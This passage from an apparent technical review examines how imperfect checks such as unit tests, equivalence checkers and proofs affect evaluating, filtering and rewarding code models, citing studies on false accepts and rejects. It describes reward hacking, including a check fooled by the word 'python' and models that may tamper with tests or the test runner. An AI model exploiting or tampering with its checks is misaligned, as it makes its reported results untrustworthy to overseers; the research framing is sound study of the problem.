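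Optimising a model against one check can raise its score on that check much more than on another. GPT-5.5 with feedback is 18.6 points better than GPT-5.5 without it on Faultless's comparison with the decompiled code, but only 2.3 points better on the comparison with the source. The comparison with the source is also biased, because it favours models trained to reproduce original code, whereas GPT-5.5 tends to keep the structure of the decompiler's output. For instance, if the compiler has copied a small function into its caller, the model has to turn the copied lines back into a call to match the source. Evaluators should therefore rank models with a check that none of the models has trained on or received feedback from.

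### Filtering training data

Developers also use tests to choose training examples. A strong model writes problems, solutions and tests, and only the solutions that pass go into the training set. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examined 873 attempts from the data used to train one coding model. In 19.4% of them, the patch passed its tests but behaved differently from the real fix on a case that the bug report described.

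Filtering training solutions more strictly can make the trained model worse. In *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on solutions filtered in different ways, with the same amount of data each time. Requiring each solution to pass two tests instead of one raised the share of benchmark problems solved at the first attempt by 3 points, but requiring three or four lowered it again. The stricter filters had removed a disproportionate number of hard problems. In a separate comparison, training on a set with more hard problems gave a score 6 points higher than training on a set with more easy problems.

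Many of the rejected solutions may have been right. Gureja and colleagues had programmers write new tests for 300 samples, and 49% of the samples that failed the machine-written tests passed those written by junior programmers. Some of that 49% may still be wrong, because the new tests could miss errors too. For most programming languages, the best results came from keeping solutions that passed 60 to 80% of their tests. This worked only when the tests were demanding. On a difficult benchmark, lowering the threshold to 70% improved results by about a point when the tests targeted edge cases, but worsened them by half a point when the tests were simple.

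Correctness still mattered. Gureja and colleagues trained models on two sets of solutions to the same problems, one passing 85% of its tests on average and the other 5%. The model trained on the better solutions scored 3 points higher, which is half the gain from harder problems, although the experiments used different data. A filter can therefore do more harm by rejecting correct solutions to hard problems than by letting some wrong ones in. However, Gureja and colleagues also measured the trained models with unit tests, so a model that had learned subtle errors that tests miss would have lost no points for them.

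A graph match would be a poor filter for the same reason. It would keep only solutions that closely resemble the reference, so training on them would add little to training on the references themselves.

### Rewarding a model

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several programs for each task, and training makes those that scored above the group's average more likely. If the check's errors are random, a correct program scores $1-r$ on average and a wrong one scores $a$. The difference is $J$, which also determines whether a ranking is preserved. Training should favour correct programs when $J$ is positive, favour wrong programs when it is negative, and drift without favouring either when it is zero.

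Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, tested this prediction by randomly flipping unit-test verdicts while training a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of new problems on the first attempt.

| Correct programs rejected (r) | Wrong programs accepted (a) | J | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 10% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
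| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

A check that rejected 70% of correct programs was still a usable reward. At the same J, false accepts did slightly more damage than false rejects. If we again suppose that 80% of the disputed predictions are equivalent, J on the 881 decompiled functions is about 0.5 for codealign and about 0.7 for both Faultless and the unit tests. If errors were random, Faultless and the tests would be about equally good rewards.

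Real errors are systematic, and this matters more than their number. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) found that reversing every verdict in a randomly chosen 20% of groups barely harmed training. The reversed groups push the model the wrong way, but the other 80% outweigh them. An error that depends on the program's form is more dangerous because the model can learn to produce that form. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) studied such errors in controlled experiments. In one of them, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), the check on arithmetic problems wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python". Accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct check.

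False rejects also steer a model if they follow a pattern. Gupta and Joshi, who reviewed 58 studies of faulty checks in training, mention a model that learned to answer in Chinese because the check rejected answers in English. A model trained against a graph match would similarly learn to avoid formulas like B's. This pressure is partly useful for a decompiler, since its users want code close to the original source, and developers even add it on purpose. *SK2Decompile* (2025) describes a reward for similarity to the source, chosen partly because writing unit tests for real programs takes too much effort. *Binary Decompilation LLM with Feedback-Driven Multi-Turn Refinement* (2026) combines a reward for passing tests with one for source-like structure. But if the goal is to make a program faster, a reward for resembling the slow original works against that goal.

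Ordinary gaps in a test suite seem to do less harm than an error like the "python" one. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained models on the original tests of the Python benchmark MBPP and on a stricter version. The weaker tests inflated the training reward, but the models did equally well on held-out problems, and they did not produce more rewarded wrong code even when training ran twice as long. A likely reason is that a correct program earns the same reward as a wrong one that passes, so the model gains nothing by switching to wrong programs. It does gain on tasks where it can write a program that passes but cannot write a correct one.

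A model trained on test rewards may also learn to tamper with the tests or the program that runs them, if it can reach them, instead of improving its code. Tests that do not match the task description can also waste training. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) used a language-model judge to remove tasks with unclear instructions or mismatched tests. Training on the remaining tasks gave better results on two of three repository-level benchmarks and about the same on the third.

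False accepts are the most harmful errors a reward can make when a model can learn to trigger them, and a machine-checked proof removes most opportunities to do so. The self-play experiment in Haskell used verified proofs as training data, and proofs have worked as a reward in mathematics. Gupta and Joshi describe a system that took the model's most common answer to a problem and rewarded it only if it had a Lean proof. One model trained this way averaged 35.40 over nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 for training on the known answers. However, about 15% of the answers the system accepted were wrong, because the translation of a problem into Lean can be wrong.

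An equivalence check uses the reference program as its specification, so no one has to translate the requirements into a formal one. But the checker's formal model of the programming language can still be wrong. If it treats C integers as unbounded, the check would miss overflow errors, and training would reward the language model every time it wrote one.
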